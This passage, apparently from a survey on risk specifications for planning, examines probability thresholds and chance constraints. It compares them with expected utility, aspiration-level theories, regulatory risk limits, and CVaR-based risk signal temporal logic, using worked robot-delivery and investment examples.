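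The same choice arises in robot planning. If a planner checks a formula such as $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{G}\ safe]$ only once, at the start, the formula is a total probability constraint, so the robot never has a reason to avoid a sensor. Applying the limit again after each observation keeps the hospital robot out of the playground, but it can create a reason to avoid the flood forecast.

In the coin example with options A and B, the agent picks B before the toss, for an average reward of 5. If somebody offers to show it the coin first, the agent can foresee that on heads it would face a plain choice between A and B, and would take A because B exceeds the limit. Looking would lower the average reward to 0.5, so the agent declines. Wakker proves that the same argument works for any violation of independence, provided that the agent predicts its own later choices, can't bind itself in advance,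 and judges each choice only by what lies ahead. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can bind itself. Chow and Pavone's updated risk allowance in effect binds the agent, by making the currently acceptable risk depend on past luck.

People also avoid information for ordinary reasons, such as fear or the effort of dealing with it. Wakker sets these aside because he thinks a model should include them explicitly. He admits that this can make his argument look circular, and that one may read it as a proposal for how to set up decision theory rather than a proof that independence is right. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, by Schlee (1991), further weakens the conclusion by showing that an agent that violates independence but satisfies a weak dominance axiom never assigns a negative value to perfect information. This result does not help the chance constraint,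 because perfect information does the most harm in the small case above.

A constant penalty for failure removes the dilemma. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent's net value in the small case is 100 − 40 = 60 without information, 78 with the sensor and 96 with full knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues propose this approach for climate policy and call it cost-risk analysis. They admit that people find it hard to say what the penalty should be.

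### Thresholds as public standards

The best argument for thresholds is that people can agree on a limit without agreeing on how much preventing harm is worth. Suppose three members of a city council value preventing an injury at 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million dollars. All three might still vote for a limit of one injury in 10,000 robot trips. An inspector can check the limit against the accident record without knowing anybody's utility function. On climate, Schmidt and colleagues cite critics who say that putting deaths, lost species and a collapsing ice sheet into one monetary total conceals ethical dilemmas. Governments adopted the 2°C target without settling such questions.

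People can have good reasons to adopt a limit even though no single rational agent would choose by it, because the axioms describe the preferences of one agent, not those of a council. But a limit only postpones the disagreement about prices. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 provides for reconsidering the climate target in light of new science, and any rule for revising a target has to weigh costs against risks. Arzac likewise notes that advocates of chance constraints let the final choice of limit depend on how much wealth it would cost. He advises an investor to compute the best portfolio for every limit before choosing one. Choosing a public standard this way would defeat its purpose, because the limit would vary from case to case with the costs.

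### Limits on harm to others

One can also reply that the objection about prices assumes the agent is entitled to trade risk for savings. A person may reasonably accept a higher risk of breaking their own leg in return for a shorter walk. But when someone else bears the risk, a limit expresses the idea that the walker's saving, however large, doesn't give them permission to exceed it. The workers in the second warehouse could make the same argument to the company.

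This supports a ceiling on risk, but it doesn't entitle the planner to use all the risk the ceiling allows. Bordley and Pollock note that under modern American product liability law, a company can be liable for an injury if a negligibly more expensive design would have prevented it. The design that costs a penny more is such a case, and a company that had rejected it would have to justify that choice to a jury. A planner concerned for others also has no excuse for leaving the hazard sensor off. A limit with this purpose needs a duty to look for danger and to take cheap precautions, and a chance constraint by itself imposes neither.

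A 5% limit can't be justified by saying that other people's safety comes before any saving. Bordley and Pollock report Fishburn and LaValle's conclusion that the only axiom one could defensibly break is a form of continuity, and that a person who breaks it might treat any chance of a violation as infinitely worse than none. That person should allow no risk at all, which usually leaves either no design or an unaffordable one. A 5% limit instead gives infinite weight to an increase in risk from 5% to 5.1% and no weight to an increase from 0 to 5%.

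### Satisficing and safety first

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that real agents can't search through all possible actions for the best one. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) summarizes his alternative, satisficing, as setting a target and taking the first action that meets it. If one plan in ten meets a 0.95 threshold, a planner that checks plans in random order needs ten checks on average. Finding the best of a million plans could take a million checks, and the improvement may not justify the extra time.

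In satisficing, a threshold has a legitimate use as a rule for when to stop searching. This doesn't justify chance-constrained planning, because chance-constrained planners keep searching for the lowest cost and use up the allowed risk to reach it. If a planner has already found a safer design that costs a penny more, the effort of searching is no reason to reject it. Targets also give little guidance beyond when to stop. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, object that goals give no basis for choosing among plans that all achieve them, and no help when no plan does. They propose reading a goal as a statement about preferences with everything else equal. On that reading, a delivered parcel is better than an undelivered one in otherwise identical circumstances, but the goal implies nothing about how to rank an outcome in which the parcel is delivered and a pedestrian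 is injured.

The economist A. D. Roy's safety-first rule of 1952 has a different basis. Roy's investor wants above all to avoid disaster and so minimizes the probability of ending below a disaster level. Losing a little more money can matter enormously if it means bankruptcy, so a sensible utility function should drop sharply at the point of bankruptcy. Arzac's formula with a constant penalty for ruin has such a drop.

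Suppose utility equals wealth, minus a penalty of 50 if wealth is below the survival level of 80. An investor with 100 refuses an even bet to win or lose 30, because it carries a one-half chance of ruin and no average gain. The same investor is indifferent to an even bet of 10, which can't cause ruin. An investor with only 70 is already ruined and has a utility of 70 − 50 = 20. An even bet of 10 raises this investor's expected utility to 45, because a win restores wealth to 80. Markowitz considered this appetite for risk a defect. Arzac replies that for people below subsistence a gamble may be better than no change, as in the case of Mr. G and his loan shark.

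Safety-first reasoning justifies a threshold on wealth, because outcomes become sharply worse when wealth falls below the point of ruin, but it doesn't justify a threshold on probability. A 5.1% probability of ruin is only slightly worse than a 5% probability, however terrible ruin may be.

### Beating an uncertain target

Perhaps the most surprising defense of probability thresholds comes from expected utility theory itself. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that one can read the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it does better than another, independent gamble. Bordley and LiCalzi extend the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, which don't take the probabilities as given.

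The argument is short. Scale a bounded utility function $U$ so that it rises from 0 to 1. It then has the form of a cumulative probability distribution, so we can invent an uncertain target $T$ for which $U(x)=\Pr(T\le x)$. If $T$ is independent of the reward $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,U(X)=\sum_x \Pr(X=x)\Pr(T\le x)=\Pr(X\ge T).$$

Suppose one agent assigns utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 to earning nothing, 50 and 100. A second agent wants the best chance of having enough, but doesn't yet know whether it will need 50, which has probability 0.7, or 100, which has probability 0.3. Both agents value a certain 50 at 0.7 and an even chance of 100 at 0.5, and they would make the same choices.

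Maximizing a probability of success is thus no less rational than maximizing expected utility, as long as the definition of success is allowed to be uncertain. This uncertainty also removes some of the waste described earlier. If the delivery robot's latest useful arrival time is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 minutes after the start, the 600-minute detour now has a 0.39 chance of a useful delivery, compared with 0.95 for the corridor. The stairs still have the highest chance, 0.97, because a fall onto a person still counts only as a missed delivery.

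Bordley and LiCalzi also see an advantage for groups. Managers who can't agree on values may still be able to agree on what profit the firm needs to survive, since that is partly a question of fact.

The equivalence has limits. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the target and the outcome are independent. The simple formula therefore fails if customers need their parcels sooner on flooded days, when the robot is also slower. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, by Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), shows that a utility function over several attributes, such as cost and safety, can't always take the form of a probability of meeting targets. The result also supports maximizing a probability, but doesn't justify treating all plans with a probability of at least 0.95 as equally good.

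Bordley and Pollock use the idea to replace chance constraints in engineering. Their planner maximizes the probability that a design meets every safety constraint and also stays within an uncertain budget. If the budget is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, a design that costs $50 and is safe with probability 0.95 scores 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A perfectly safe design gets the same score at $52.50, so the planner would spend up to $2.50 more to eliminate the risk.

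For a design that costs $90, though, the planner would spend only 50 cents to remove the same 5% risk. The implied price of a failure falls from $50 to $10 because a product that will probably exceed its budget is already unlikely to succeed, so removing the risk improves its chances less. These choices are consistent with the axioms, but they imply that an unsafe product and an overspent budget are equally bad.

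## Do people judge risks by probability thresholds?

A rule can break the axioms of rational choice and still describe how people choose. The claim that people use probability thresholds has two parts, which need separate evidence. The first is that people care about the overall probability of reaching a target, over and above the amounts they stand to win or lose. The second is that they accept an option when that probability exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.95, and reject it otherwise. Someone who pays extra to raise the chance of catching a train from 0.97 to 0.99 cares about the probability of success but isn't using a threshold of 0.95, since both probabilities exceed it.

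There is decent evidence that many people care about the probability of reaching a target, but very little evidence that they apply a fixed cut-off to it.

### Security, potential and aspiration

The psychologist Lola Lopes (1986), in *Between Hope and Fear*, set out what is now called SP/A (security, potential and aspiration) theory. In her account, most people want security and look mainly at a gamble's worst outcomes, while some want potential and look mainly at its best. She treats this difference as a lasting trait, but the aspiration level, the outcome a person treats as the line between success and failure, depends on the situation.

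The two factors can conflict. Suppose a cautious person faces several lotteries, each with an average loss of $100, and hopes to lose no more than $50. A certain loss of $100 is the most secure option but can't meet that target. A long shot that may cost nothing or as much as $439 has a fair chance of meeting it but is the least secure. Lopes gives each lottery a security score, from 1 for the certain loss to 0 for the long shot, and multiplies it by the probability of reaching the aspiration level. Both extremes get 0, so the person prefers a lottery in between. With gains, the two factors don't conflict, because a certain $100 is the most secure option and also meets a target of $50.

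Lopes and Sandra Schneider tested this on 30 people who had always chosen a sure gain over a gamble with the same average, and 30 who had chosen the gamble at least four times out of five. The cautious group preferred less risky lotteries when the outcomes were gains, but moderately risky ones when the outcomes were losses. The other group showed roughly the opposite pattern. Lopes based her predictions on security scores and aspiration levels she had made up, so the results support the general pattern but not any particular number.

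Aspiration levels also change with the available options. One of Lopes's participants was content with a lottery that paid at least $70, but when a sure $100 was available, she took it because the lottery might pay less. With losses, she accepted a lottery that could cost her $130, but found a certain loss of $100 "too hard for me to swallow". If an engineer asks such a person to define success, the answer may hold only for the options that person has in mind.

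### A jump in utility

Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, give the idea a simpler mathematical form. They add the overall probabilities of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility:

$$V=\sum_i p_i\,v(x_i)+\mu^{+}\Pr(\text{success})-\mu^{-}\Pr(\text{failure}).$$

Here $v(x_i)$ is the value of outcome $x_i$, and the weights $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are zero or positive. They prove that this is the same as expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the aspiration level.

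If no outcome falls exactly on the aspiration level, the two probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the formula then has the same form as Arzac's rule for investors, with a penalty of $\mu^{+}+\mu^{-}$ on failure. So a person who fits the model cares about the probability of success but has no cut-off. They would accept any increase in risk for a large enough gain, and they value any reduction in risk.

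The model predicts that the same person will sometimes gamble and sometimes play safe. Suppose the target is 100, the penalty for missing it is 20, and value otherwise equals money. The person can choose between a gamble that pays 90 or 110 and a certain payment equal to the gamble's average payoff.

| Probability of 110 | Average payoff | Value of the sure average | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
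| 0.25 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

The person gambles when success is unlikely, because the sure amount falls short of the target. They take the sure amount when success is likely, because it is enough and gambling would only put it at risk. The switch comes at a probability of 0.5, but this point depends on the payoffs, so it isn't a fixed probability threshold. If the gamble pays 60 or 110, the switch comes at 0.8. This pattern is also the opposite of a chance constraint, which forbids gambles when success is unlikely.

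Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, start from such reversals and distinguish four kinds. In two, people gamble when success is unlikely and turn cautious when it is likely, as in the table. With "failure avoidance", a person facing a given failure will gamble to escape it even if the success on offer is tiny. With "success attachment", a person with a given success in view will gamble for it even if the failure they would otherwise suffer is tiny. In the other two kinds, people are cautious when success is unlikely and gamble when it is likely. *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure* (2026), a set of slides on the theory, gives the example of a household in debt that turns down a rescue that is unlikely to work but takes a risky investment once it is likely enough to restore solvency.

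Alaoui and Penta prove that one person can show both failure avoidance and success attachment at the same target only if utility jumps there. If utility has only a kink, its slope must drop at the target for failure avoidance and rise for success attachment. In prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, the value function has a kink where the slope drops. Experiments can therefore in principle distinguish a jump from a kink, although people treat the target as special in both cases.

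### Moving the outcomes past the line

One way to test whether people judge gambles against a target is to add the same amount to every outcome of two gambles. This preserves the difference between their averages and the spread of each, but it can move all of one gamble's outcomes to one side of the target. In *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980) did this in three experiments, with zero as the target. The following pair of gambles has the same structure as theirs.

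| | Gamble I (probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | Gamble II (probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 0, −50 | 20, 0, −20 |
| Add 30 | 70, 30, −20 | 50, 30, 10 |
| Subtract 30 | 10, −30, −80 | −10, −30, −50 |

After the addition, gamble II can't lose. After the subtraction, it can't win, while gamble I still wins half the time.

In the first experiment, 30 students chose gambles like I in 23% of the critical pairs after an addition and in 67% after a subtraction. Their choices showed little sign of reversing when the shift was too small to move a whole gamble past zero. The effect was larger in the second experiment, with 42 undergraduates. In its two problems, 86% and 90% chose the gamble that could only win, but 14% and 12% chose the same gamble once it could only lose. The third experiment, with 84 managers at European firms, multiplied the amounts by $100,000. The managers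 chose gambles like I in 35% of cases after an addition and 66% after a subtraction.

The managers' instructions set a return of zero as the standard for judging their decisions, which more or less gave them the target. The students in the first experiment received a fixed hourly wage or course credit, so their choices didn't affect what they received. A more serious problem is that prospect theory predicts the same reversals without any jump, because its value function describes people as cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

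The results also give little support to a cut-off at a number like 0.95. Payne and colleagues suggest that people screen options by their probability of failure mainly when one option is certain to fail or certain to succeed and the other is not. If both options can succeed or fail, they expect people to trade probabilities off against amounts. Ten of the students thought aloud as they chose, and several began by noticing that an option could only win or only lose, then weighed the amounts.

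### A jump or a kink?

Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, designed lotteries to separate the probability of losing from the size of the losses. In the main task, 141 students chose between two lotteries with four equally likely outcomes in euros:

- LOW: −45, +0.50, +1, +52
- HIGH: −40, −1, −0.50, +56

LOW loses a quarter of the time and HIGH three quarters of the time, but two of HIGH's losses are trivial. HIGH also has the higher average (3.63 against 2.13), the smaller worst loss and the larger prize, and prospect theory with its usual settings ranks it higher. Yet 68.8% of people chose LOW. That share fell to 41.8% when Zeisberger lowered the middle outcomes slightly so that both lotteries lost three quarters of the time, and to 51.1% when he raised them so that both lost a quarter of the time.

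Those who chose LOW gave up €1.50 on average to cut the probability of a loss by 0.5, which implies a penalty of at least €3 per loss if they otherwise valued money in proportion to its amount. Loss aversion, the kink in prospect theory, adds a penalty proportional to the size of the loss, so it has little effect on a loss of 50 cents, whereas with a jump the full penalty applies even to a loss that small.

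In another experiment, each of 74 students saw only one lottery and decided how much to invest in it over 25 rounds. By the last ten rounds, students whose lottery usually made a small gain were investing 67.8% of their money, while those whose lottery usually made a small loss but had a much better average return were investing 38.5%. This difference was probably due partly to misjudging the returns. A week later, the students were asked how much they would have had if they had always invested everything. The typical answers were 24.5 francs for the worse lottery and 23.0 for the better one, but the correct figures were 22.0 and 29.9. Some students may therefore have invested less in the better lottery because they underestimated its return, without disliking losses as such.

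Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested for the jump directly in two experiments, with both simple and complicated lotteries, and found no support for an aspiration level at zero. Their overall results fit prospect theory, but they note that people with different aspiration levels could produce them too. If aspiration levels are spread evenly between −20 and 20, for example, moving an outcome from −1 to +1 crosses the aspiration level of only one person in twenty, so the group average could look smooth even if everyone had a jump.

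The tasks also differed. According to Zeisberger, Diecidue and colleagues measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people find as good as a gamble. Counting the losses is a useful shortcut for comparing two lotteries, but perhaps less useful for pricing one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zeisberger's investors saw only one lottery and still showed the effect.

*An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions* (Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel, 2014) tracked people's eye movements and choices. It found that when gambles have many outcomes, people often pick the one with the best overall chance of winning, but that this varies with the context and the person. Schneider's *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level* tested 89 people. Some rounds paid a small prize to everyone who reached a modest total, and others paid only the two highest scorers.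 Slightly more than half the participants played safe for the modest target and took risks when only the top two would win. The rest didn't change their choices.

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship* (Bakó and Neszveda, 2024) cites research on marathon runners, who work hard to reach a chosen time but care little how far they miss it by, and on companies, whose reported earnings show a break at the level they aim for. In both cases people picked a target that mattered to them, which an experimenter who assumes that everyone's target is zero may easily miss.

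### The special status of certainty

In a well-known problem from prospect theory, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. In the original study, 80% took the sure amount. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky divided both probabilities by four, leaving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize. The ratio of the probabilities is the same in both problems, so the reversal violates the independence axiom, but only the first problem offers a certain prize. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that people generally give too much weight to sure things and to improbable events, compared with events of moderate probability.

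Tversky and Kahneman (1992) express this with a function that turns a stated probability $p$ into the weight it gets in a decision:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Their estimate of γ for gains is 0.61. It gives the following weights.

| Change in probability | Change in weight | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.421 to 0.447 | 0.026 |
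| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.712 to 0.793 | 0.081 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.793 to 1 | 0.207 |

Raising a probability from 0.95 to 1 adds about eight times as much weight as raising it from 0.50 to 0.55. So the typical person would pay a good deal to remove the last 5% chance of failure, which a planner with a threshold of 0.95 ignores.

The formula describes a typical participant choosing among simple gambles for money, and individuals differ a lot. It also doesn't explain why certainty is special. Kahneman and Tversky compare the effect to the way people hear a gradual change between two speech sounds as a sudden switch. Lopes suggests a more practical reason: a sure thing lets people plan without waiting for the outcome of a gamble. A hospital that knows a sample will arrive doesn't need to keep a second courier on call, but it does if the chance of arrival is 0.95, and probably even if it is 0.99.

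### Acceptable risk depends on what it buys

People do not seem to apply one probability threshold to risks as different as skiing, surgery and nuclear power. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates per hour of exposure with estimates of the benefits of various activities. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also found that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

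Starr's exact figures deserve little trust. He inferred what people accept from the risks they already live with, but people may not know those risks or be able to avoid them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly, in a study published in 1978. The 76 participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also said how much safer each should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be.

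The participants considered most of the current risks too high, which counts against inferring what people accept from existing death rates. Their ratings of current risk were only weakly related to benefit, but the level of risk they called acceptable rose with benefit. That level also depended on characteristics such as whether the risk was voluntary, familiar or dreaded. In later work covering more activities, Slovic and colleagues found that dread, which is associated with catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable hazards, was the characteristic most closely linked to people's wish for stricter regulation.

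Separate thresholds for each kind of risk fit the dread results well enough, and a specification can copy them with separate limits for separate hazards. They fit the effect of benefit less easily. A patient with a fatal disease may accept an operation that kills one patient in ten but refuse a cosmetic operation that kills one in a thousand. If the limit has to rise with whatever the person stands to gain, it is a trade-off between risk and reward, like the risk-bounding function that Ayton and Williams gave their underwater vehicle. Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that the risk is one of the things that come with an option.

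### Institutions that publish numbers

Regulators state numerical limits, which seem to be the best evidence for thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its tolerability-of-risk framework in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. The framework sets two boundaries for a person's annual risk of death.

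| Annual risk of death | What the framework asks for |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop or reduce the risk, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between the boundaries | Reduce the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing beyond keeping existing precautions in place |

Most decisions fall in the middle band, where cost still matters. For example, a chemical plant might expose each of 1,000 neighbors to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, or 0.05 expected deaths a year in total. A new valve would halve the risk, preventing 0.025 deaths a year. The 2001 guidance used a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing a death, so the valve's benefit is worth about £25,000 a year. "Grossly more" has no fixed meaning, but if it means three times the benefit, the plant has to install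 the valve unless it costs more than £75,000 a year.

A chance-constrained planner with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would not buy the valve at any price. If removing existing precautions saved money, it would remove them until the risk doubled.

The upper boundary does work like a threshold, though HSE presents it as guidance rather than a rigid line. The figure for workers roughly matches the risk in the most dangerous occupations at the time, and the risk in most industries was far below it. The figure therefore reflects what British society had already tolerated, so it has the same weakness as Starr's method.

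Dutch law has something closer to a real cut-off. It doesn't allow homes where a person who was always present would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident at a hazardous plant. But for accidents that could kill many people at once, the authorities use a guide value, which they may exceed if they can justify it.

For large airliners, American and European authorities want any catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for hazardous conditions, which might kill a few of the people on board, and one in 100,000 for major ones.

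The authorities derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a historical accident rate, not from a survey of what passengers would accept. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the resulting one in ten million equally among them, just as early chance-constrained planners divided risk equally. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers have to check the figure by calculation instead of testing. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

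For a manufacturer seeking approval, these targets are close to true cut-offs, because saving money doesn't excuse a system that misses them. But authorities do consider cost when they write new rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, compares the cost of a proposed safety rule with the value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent.

### What a fixed threshold gets right and wrong

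Probability thresholds describe people most accurately when they are ruling options out. People notice whether an option can reach their target at all, and regulators set a ceiling on risk above which they normally won't consider arguments about benefits. Many people also count a near miss as a failure, so a specification that splits runs into successes and failures is a less crude description of their judgments than it may seem, provided it draws the line where they would.

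A probability threshold poorly describes how people value improvements on either side of it. If a user's threshold is 0.95, raising a robot's chance of success from 0.94 to 0.96 should make an unacceptable risk acceptable, and raising it from 0.96 to 1 should add nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the first improvement adds 0.041 to the decision weight of success and the second adds 0.185, so the typical person would value the second more than four times as much.

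## Do measures that count the severity of failure do better?

A probability threshold limits how often a robot fails, but not how badly. Banks and insurers have long used risk measures that account for both, and since about 2020 robotics researchers have been building such measures into temporal logic. To use them, an engineer has to assign a number to the harm of each outcome.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

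Let $L$ be the harm done in a run and α the share of worst runs that the engineer worries about, here 0.05. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the harm exceeds in no more than a share α of runs:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{d:\Pr(L\le d)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

A chance constraint is a limit on value at risk, which is the smallest number that the harm $L$ stays within with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The constraint $\Pr(L\le d)\ge 1-\alpha$ holds exactly when the value at risk is at most $d$, because raising a limit never makes the harm less likely to stay within it. With $L=0$ for success, $L=1$ for failure, $d=0$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the ordinary requirement to succeed with probability at least 0.95. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use this relation in an algorithm that fixes a target, minimizes the probability of missing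 it, and then adjusts the target.

Value at risk can therefore ignore how severe a failure is, as the threshold does. Suppose a late parcel has harm 1 and a fall onto a person has harm 1,000. All three of the delivery robot's routes fail less than 5% of the time, so all three have a value at risk of 0. It would still be 0 if a fall had harm 1 million.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst share α of runs. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write it as a minimization:

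$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The value at risk is always a minimizing $t$. It is 0 for each route, so each route's CVaR is its average harm divided by 0.05.

| Route | Value at risk | Average harm | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Stairs | 0 | 30 | 600 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.029 | 0.58 |

Textbooks often define CVaR as the average harm in runs at or beyond the value at risk. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this definition fails when many runs share the same outcome, as they do here. The value at risk in the corridor is 0 and every run has harm of at least 0, so the textbook average would cover all the runs and come to 0.04. The correct calculation averages only the worst 5% of runs, made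 up of the 4% of all runs that have late parcels and another 1% that are on time, and gives 0.8.

A robot that minimizes CVaR avoids the stairs but still takes the 600-minute detour, because the harm measure does not include time. A limit on CVaR works better. If the robot takes the fastest route whose CVaR is at most 0.9, it chooses the corridor, as most people would. This limit allows late parcels on up to 4.5% of trips, falls on up to about one trip in 22,000, or a mixture of the two.

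Weighting failures by severity is enough to produce the ranking in this example. Average harm ranks the routes in the same order as CVaR, because each route fails less than 5% of the time. The two measures can disagree when minor failures are common. Suppose a courtyard route makes the parcel late on 30% of trips, and a terrace route is never late but has a 0.0002 probability of a fall. The terrace route has the lower average harm, 0.2 against 0.3, but the higher CVaR, 4 against 1, because the worst 5% of its trips include all the falls.

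Safaoui and colleagues also object to value at risk on more formal grounds. They want a risk measure to be coherent, meaning that it satisfies four axioms. One of these, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two activities together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. One trip by the stairs has a value at risk of 0. Two independent trips have a 0.059 probability of at least one fall, which exceeds 0.05, so their value at risk is 1,000, which violates subadditivity. The CVaR of the two trips is 1,018, less than twice the 600 for one trip. An engineer who adds up the values at risk of single trips can therefore conclude that a dangerous schedule carries no risk.

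### Severity in temporal logic

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. Signal temporal logic (STL) is related to LTL, but its basic statements, called predicates, compare a measured quantity with a limit, such as "the robot is at least 1 meter from the person". We can therefore score how far a run is from violating the formula, and this score is called robustness. A predicate's score is the margin by which it holds. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" the highest.

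If a robot is 3.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 2.0 meters from a person at four successive moments, its margins over a 1-meter limit are 2.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0. The formula "always at least 1 meter away" then has a robustness of −0.2, the smallest of these margins. A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

Robustness measures distance from the limit, which may be a poor guide to harm. Coming 20 centimeters too close to a cushion gets the same score as coming 20 centimeters too close to a child. The score for "always" also depends only on the worst moment, so staying too close for a minute scores the same as doing so for a second if the closest distance is the same.

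Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, combined such margins with risk measures. In a chance predicate, the margin $h$ must be at least 0 with some probability δ. Their risk signal temporal logic also has risk predicates, which are true if

$$R(-h)\le\gamma,$$

where $R$ is a risk measure such as CVaR and γ is the limit. Suppose a robot near a walkway has two places to stop. At the first, it stays 1 meter clear with probability 0.96 and otherwise ends up 0.1 meters into the walkway. At the second, it stays 1 meter clear with probability 0.97 and otherwise ends up 5 meters in. Both places satisfy a chance predicate with δ = 0.95. Over the worst 5% of cases, the average intrusion is −0.12 meters at the first (on average the robot is still clear) and 2.6 meters at the second, so a risk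 predicate with γ = 0 allows only the first.

Lindemann and colleagues compare two paths past a pair of obstacles whose positions are uncertain. One path reaches the middle of the goal region, while the other stops short of it. When the uncertainty is small, the path that reaches the middle ranks higher under both chance predicates and CVaR predicates. When the variance of the obstacles' positions doubles, that path still ranks higher under the chance predicates, but the other ranks higher under the CVaR predicates because avoiding the obstacles now matters more.

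The logic applies the risk measure to each moment separately, so it can express "the risk from the obstacle is always below γ", but not a limit on the risk of the whole run. Lindemann and colleagues chose this form because it is easier to compute with. Like every stage-wise constraint, it lets small risks at each step add up to a large risk over the run. If each of 100 independent steps has a 0.00005 probability of a fall with harm 1,000, the CVaR of each step is 1, but the CVaR of the total harm is 100.

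Safaoui and colleagues define risk for a whole formula, but they set it to the highest risk at any single moment, so the same example has a risk of 1. They do protect against a wrong model, because their planner uses only the mean and variance of a disturbance and guards against every distribution that fits them. At a 5% level, the plan must stay about 4.4 standard deviations from the limit, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution.

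### Planning with risk predicates

*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for a robot whose position is uncertain and can be measured more accurately in some places than in others. The planner tracks an estimate of the position and the estimate's uncertainty. Representing that uncertainty with the inverse of the covariance matrix, instead of the matrix itself, turns the risk predicates into convex constraints, for which solvers can find a global optimum. Han and colleagues prove that whenever a plan exists in their model, the method finds the best one.

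In the first test, the robot had to pass between two obstacles, but the gap was too narrow for its initial uncertainty. It first made a detour to a well-lit spot where its measurements were accurate, although the specification contains no requirement to gather information. The new planner took 83 seconds and reached a robustness of 0.146, while an older gradient-based method took 170 seconds and reached 0.129. In the second test, the robot had to move slowly until it knew its position well. The new planner took 5.6 seconds, while the older method found no valid plan in 204 seconds.

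The risk predicates in this planner use value at risk, so despite the name of the logic, they do not measure how bad a failure is. Han and colleagues note that each predicate is equivalent to a chance constraint with a margin. For a robot whose distance from a wall has a mean of 1 meter and a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, the score at a 5% risk level is $1-1.645\times0.3$, or about 0.51 meters. The worst 5% of cases can be arbitrarily bad without affecting this score, unless they also change the mean or the standard deviation.

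The planner does improve on an ordinary chance constraint in another way, by maximizing the margin minus a small penalty for effort, so it favors plans that are safer than the limit requires. But the margin of a formula is the lowest of several scores that can have different units. In the second test, the best plan had equal margins for speed, uncertainty and position, which means the planner gave one unit of each equal weight.

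The robot seeks out measurements, but this does not resolve Blau's dilemma, in which a chance-constrained planner avoids information because it might be bad news. The robot's planner assumes that every future measurement will match its prediction, so in its plans measurements can reduce uncertainty but are never bad news.

### Why a better average score can mean more failures

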